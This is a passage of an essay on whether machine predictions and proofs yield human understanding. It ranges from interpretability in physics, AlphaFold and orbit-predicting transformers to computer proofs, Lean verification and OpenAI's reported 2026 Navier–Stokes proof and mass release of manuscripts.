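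Krenn and colleagues say that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, and that this should always be possible, even far beyond what experts now know. Schwartz raises a good objection: if a machine can grasp concepts that people cannot, its failure to teach those concepts would reflect the limits of the student. Many people who understand a subject also teach it badly, which is further evidence against the claim. Krenn and colleagues give no argument for it, and it resembles Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimistic conjecture about alien concepts. Schwartz's argument does not count against their other claim, that successful teaching is enough to show understanding.

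In a footnote to their article, they allow that the student and the referee could also be machines, and that the test uses humans only to keep it simple. With a machine as the student, a machine teacher could demonstrate its understanding of something no person could follow, but people would then have to rely on the referee's verdict.

### Physicists on what physics needs

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) takes understanding the world to be the primary goal of science, and concludes that machine learning can serve science fully only if experts can understand the concepts behind its predictions. This argument will not persuade anyone who shares Schwartz's doubts about the premise, but the paper also claims practical benefits, such as greater trust in black boxes and fewer errors.

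The case for rigour is stronger than the claim about trust, because explanations can raise people's trust in a model without making them better at judging it. In the quark-gluon study, most of the network's advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the simulator. A physicist who knew which details of the simulated jets the network relied on could predict how much of that advantage would remain in real collisions.

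Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, separate two properties that physicists often conflate. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and whether people can work out, at least roughly, how its outputs depend on its inputs and parameters. Explainability concerns its scientific content, and whether people can connect what the model has learned to existing knowledge of the subject. For example, a researcher may be able to see which visual pattern part of an image network responds to without knowing what physical property the pattern represents, so that part is interpretable but not explainable. In their view, nothing in a model can be explainable without being interpretable, because people have to identify something in the model before they can relate it to physics.

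They see no scientific application that needs neither property, and say that models nobody can even partly understand, check or relate to earlier knowledge have little or no scientific value. They go further in the caption to a chart of scientific goals, saying that every goal requires some degree of both, though the amount depends on the task. A discovery requires a great deal of each. A surrogate, a network trained to reproduce a slow simulation's answers faster, can remain almost entirely opaque because the simulation already contains the physics and physicists can compare the two to find where the surrogate fails.

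Their boldest statement is the conjecture that if a model appears to have scientific or predictive value, something about it must be explainable or partly interpretable.

Research on earthquake aftershocks fits the conjecture well. In *Deep Learning of Aftershock Patterns Following Large Earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks would occur. It scored an AUC of 0.849, far above the standard measure of stress. They found that a few simple quantities describing the change in stress accounted for most of its predictions. A year later, Mignan and Broccardo showed in *One Neuron Versus Deep Learning in Aftershock Prediction* that a logistic regression with two parameters scored just as well, so the network's skill had a simple explanation that its size had made hard to see.

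### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is a harder case, because nobody has found a two-parameter replacement for it. Its success at predicting the shapes of proteins won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Krenn and colleagues call it an oracle that does not directly provide new understanding, though they expect it may help people gain some. Biologists use it every day, yet Gambhir and colleagues mention it under the heading of models that are neither interpretable nor explainable, which they say have a questionable role in science.

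They soften the judgement by noting that biochemical knowledge went into the design. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other also changes, so the two tend to mutate together as the protein evolves. AlphaFold compares related proteins to find such pairs. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) later explained a little more in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. They gave the network candidate structures without any evolutionary information, and it could still rank them by quality. They inferred that it had learned an approximate energy function, a measure of which shapes are physically stable.

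The conjecture holds for AlphaFold, but only because it is so easy to satisfy. People can say something about nearly any network, even if only what its inputs are. Schwartz's claim is about the gap that remains, and the conjecture does not limit how large that gap can be.

Biologists understand fertilisation better because of a prediction by AlphaFold, although no one can follow how the network arrived at it. Deneke, Blaha and colleagues (2024), in *A Conserved Fertilization Complex Bridges Sperm and Egg in Vertebrates*, used AlphaFold to search for proteins that work together on the surface of sperm. It predicted that three proteins form a complex that binds to a protein on the egg, and laboratory experiments supported the prediction. Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that opacity is harmless in cases like this, because researchers take only an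 idea from the network and justify it by other means.

This supports Schwartz's view that opaque predictions are worth having, since the biologists did not need to understand the model. But the purpose of their work was to understand the phenomenon, and they ended up with a mechanism they could describe in ordinary biological terms.

Understanding a phenomenon can also help people find a model's mistakes. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs. In *Investigating Whether Deep Learning Models for Co-Folding Learn the Physics of Protein-Ligand Interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the part of a protein that holds a molecule in place, so that the molecule should no longer bind there. AlphaFold 3 and similar models often still placed it there. The researchers could design this test and recognise the wrong answers because they understood the chemistry.

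### Orbits without gravity

Astronomy offers a cleaner test of how far prediction and understanding can come apart, because physicists already know the law that a machine ought to find. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' later positions accurately in systems it had not seen. Isaac Newton explained such orbits by a force that grows with the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance between them:

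F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like this, the researchers gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on a planet. If it represented solar systems in Newtonian terms, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces correctly. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then used symbolic regression to find formulas that summarised the predictions. These formulas bore little resemblance to Newton's law and differed for each sample of solar systems. The same method recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had the true state of each planet.

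One could reply that the model didn't need to learn about forces to do its task. A lone planet moves round its sun in an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler described decades before Newton, and a model can extend an ellipse without representing what causes it. The training set-up also matters. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) report in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer can learn Kepler's ellipses if it predicts positions as continuous numbers and trains on slightly noisy paths. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's force. The failure in the first study therefore doesn't show that transformers can't find physical laws.

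It does show that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model has found one. This matters when scientists go beyond the data they started with. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was right, calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviations, and told astronomers where to look. They found Neptune within a degree of that position. A model that had only learned to continue the observed path of Uranus might have included the deviations in its predictions, giving nobody a reason to look for another planet.

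### A proof that nobody could survey

In empirical science, a good explanation is part of the reason to expect a prediction to hold in new conditions. In mathematics, whether a result holds is easier to separate from whether people understand it, because a valid proof covers every case even if nobody follows it.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that depended on a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. The computer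 then checked that any map containing one of these arrangements can be reduced to a smaller map, and that a four-colouring of the smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the original. A smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot exist. The checks took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no mathematician could survey the proof of the four-colour theorem from beginning to end. He compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius named Simon, who proves many theorems and then begins to announce results without proofs that others can work through. The other Martians have always found Simon to be right, so they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that accepting the four-colour theorem similarly depends on evidence that a machine is reliable. If so, our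 knowledge of at least one theorem rests partly on experience, like our knowledge of a result in physics.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people survey a proof in order to check it, and that a new way of checking does not change what a proof is. Kempe's proof supports him, since every expert could survey it and it was still wrong. But Teller's reply is about certainty, and many mathematicians had a different complaint. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields Medalist William Thurston interpreted the controversy as a wish to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Collas (2026) quotes Thurston's view that mathematicians produce "human understanding", and says this view makes them conservative about adopting new tools.

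Thurston had seen results arrive faster than understanding. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began advising students not to enter the field. He believed most of its problems were still open, but he had written for experts and explained too little of how he thought. He later put much more effort into teaching others his methods.

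Some theorems may not have a short explanation. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, studied whether one can split the whole numbers from 1 to n into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². They proved that this is possible up to n = 7,824 but not beyond. Their proof took up 200 terabytes, and although a shorter one may exist, nothing guarantees it. If mathematicians accepted only what they could follow, they might have to give up such results permanently.

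### What a proof assistant certifies

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that the familiar way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the whole argument in a form that a computer could verify. Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem in 2005.

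Both used proof assistants, which Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* describes as programs that check whether a logical argument proves the stated claim. In Lean, the one that most AI developers now use, a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. It rejects a wrong step whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Mathematicians also have to confirm that the proof adds no axioms and doesn't use "sorry", a Lean keyword that lets a writer skip a step. Lean can list added axioms and skipped steps automatically.

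A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, Fermat's last theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a version about all natural numbers would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. At least nobody could validly prove that version. A theorem whose conditions can never all hold at once is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. Every step of the proof can be correct, but the theorem doesn't apply to any actual case.

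The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, warns that formal proofs can mislead because of the translation between a computer's version of a concept and the human one. Checking the translation is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

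Writing a formal proof can produce understanding. In December 2020, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for help verifying one of his own theorems because he was not completely sure of its proof. A team led by Johan Commelin completed the verification in Lean in 2022. Scholze said that along the way he learned what made his argument work, which he had not understood when he wrote it. But he and the team learned by working through the details themselves, and they would lose that opportunity if an AI wrote the formal proof for them.

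### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is any outside force. The first equation is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, for a fluid whose density is 1, and the second is the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

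Proving any one of four statements would settle the official problem. Statements A and B say that the flow always stays smooth without an outside force, in unlimited space and in a space that repeats itself. C and D say that the flow can break down in those same settings when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the model established C and D. In its proof, the fluid begins at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed becomes infinite in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The result leaves open whether the flow can break down without an outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the published result is narrower than the announcement suggested.

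A mathematician must understand the formal statement and compare its definitions of a smooth force, a solution and finite energy with those in the official problem. If the Lean version did not require the force to be smooth, for example, a prover could make the speed infinite by applying an infinite force. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless. OpenAI says the difficulty was to make the breakdown come from the fluid's own motion.

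About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI published the Lean version with the ordinary paper, although formal proofs were extremely tedious to produce until very recently. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said that the code compiled as expected and that there seems to be a consensus that the proof is correct. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

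Mathematicians have learned much less from the 166-page paper than its result would suggest. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that it "is not written for humans" and does not show which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that getting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Gómez-Serrano expects the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

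OpenAI gives a picture of the solution, a spinning vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti as it speeds up. This begins to meet de Regt and Dieks's standard, but no one can tell from the picture, without a long calculation, whether the same thing would happen with no outside force or in a related set of equations.

In this case, people have a practical reason to want a proof they can understand. Engineers already use the equations, and knowing that a specially designed force can make them break down is unlikely to change how they design aircraft. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably yield new tools for understanding complicated flows, and so better models of turbulence and lift. Those benefits would come from the ideas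 in the proof, whereas a biologist can use AlphaFold's answers without knowing how the network reached them.

### Is understanding a luxury?

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published a letter about the race to solve famous problems. They see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, had already warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians who rely on AI risk losing the direct experience of understanding.

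In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the letter. He accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians regularly rely on theorems they have not fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, is thousands of pages long, and no one person can absorb all of it. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and thinks mathematicians should welcome machines that can discover and confirm truths they find useful.

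Nguyen is right that individuals have never understood everything they use. But in the classification, different people understood different parts, and a mathematician who got stuck could ask one of them. When OpenAI published its proof, there was apparently nobody to ask. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to work out what such proofs mean. On this point, he and the medallists differ less than his title for understanding implies. If mathematicians have to interpret a machine's proof before it is of much use, then understanding it is a necessary part of the work that still has to be done.

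M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees in the same publication that mathematics is about understanding, but accuses mathematicians of not acting on that view. Universities count papers, journals compete for results, and young researchers get jobs based on their publication lists. He writes that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

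### Seven hundred manuscripts

The problem grew on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing what it considered the significant results from about 4,000 problems it had given the unreleased model. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which calculations are hard even to approximate. They also include a claimed partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians have not confirmed these claims, and the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

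Verification has only begun. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, roughly 215 still depend on someone reading the argument. A sign error inside a formal proof would keep it from compiling, so formalising the rest should reveal more such errors. Formalisation can't show whether a result is new or important, or detect a sign error in the statement itself.

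Lean can therefore solve much of the problem of correctness faster than any referee could, which makes human understanding the bottleneck. The Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI and called the mass release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* had suggested a milder remedy in June, that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in any machine-produced result.

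The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI has published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families, and that people edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it easier to read. OpenAI also says it will pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians try to understand the major results.
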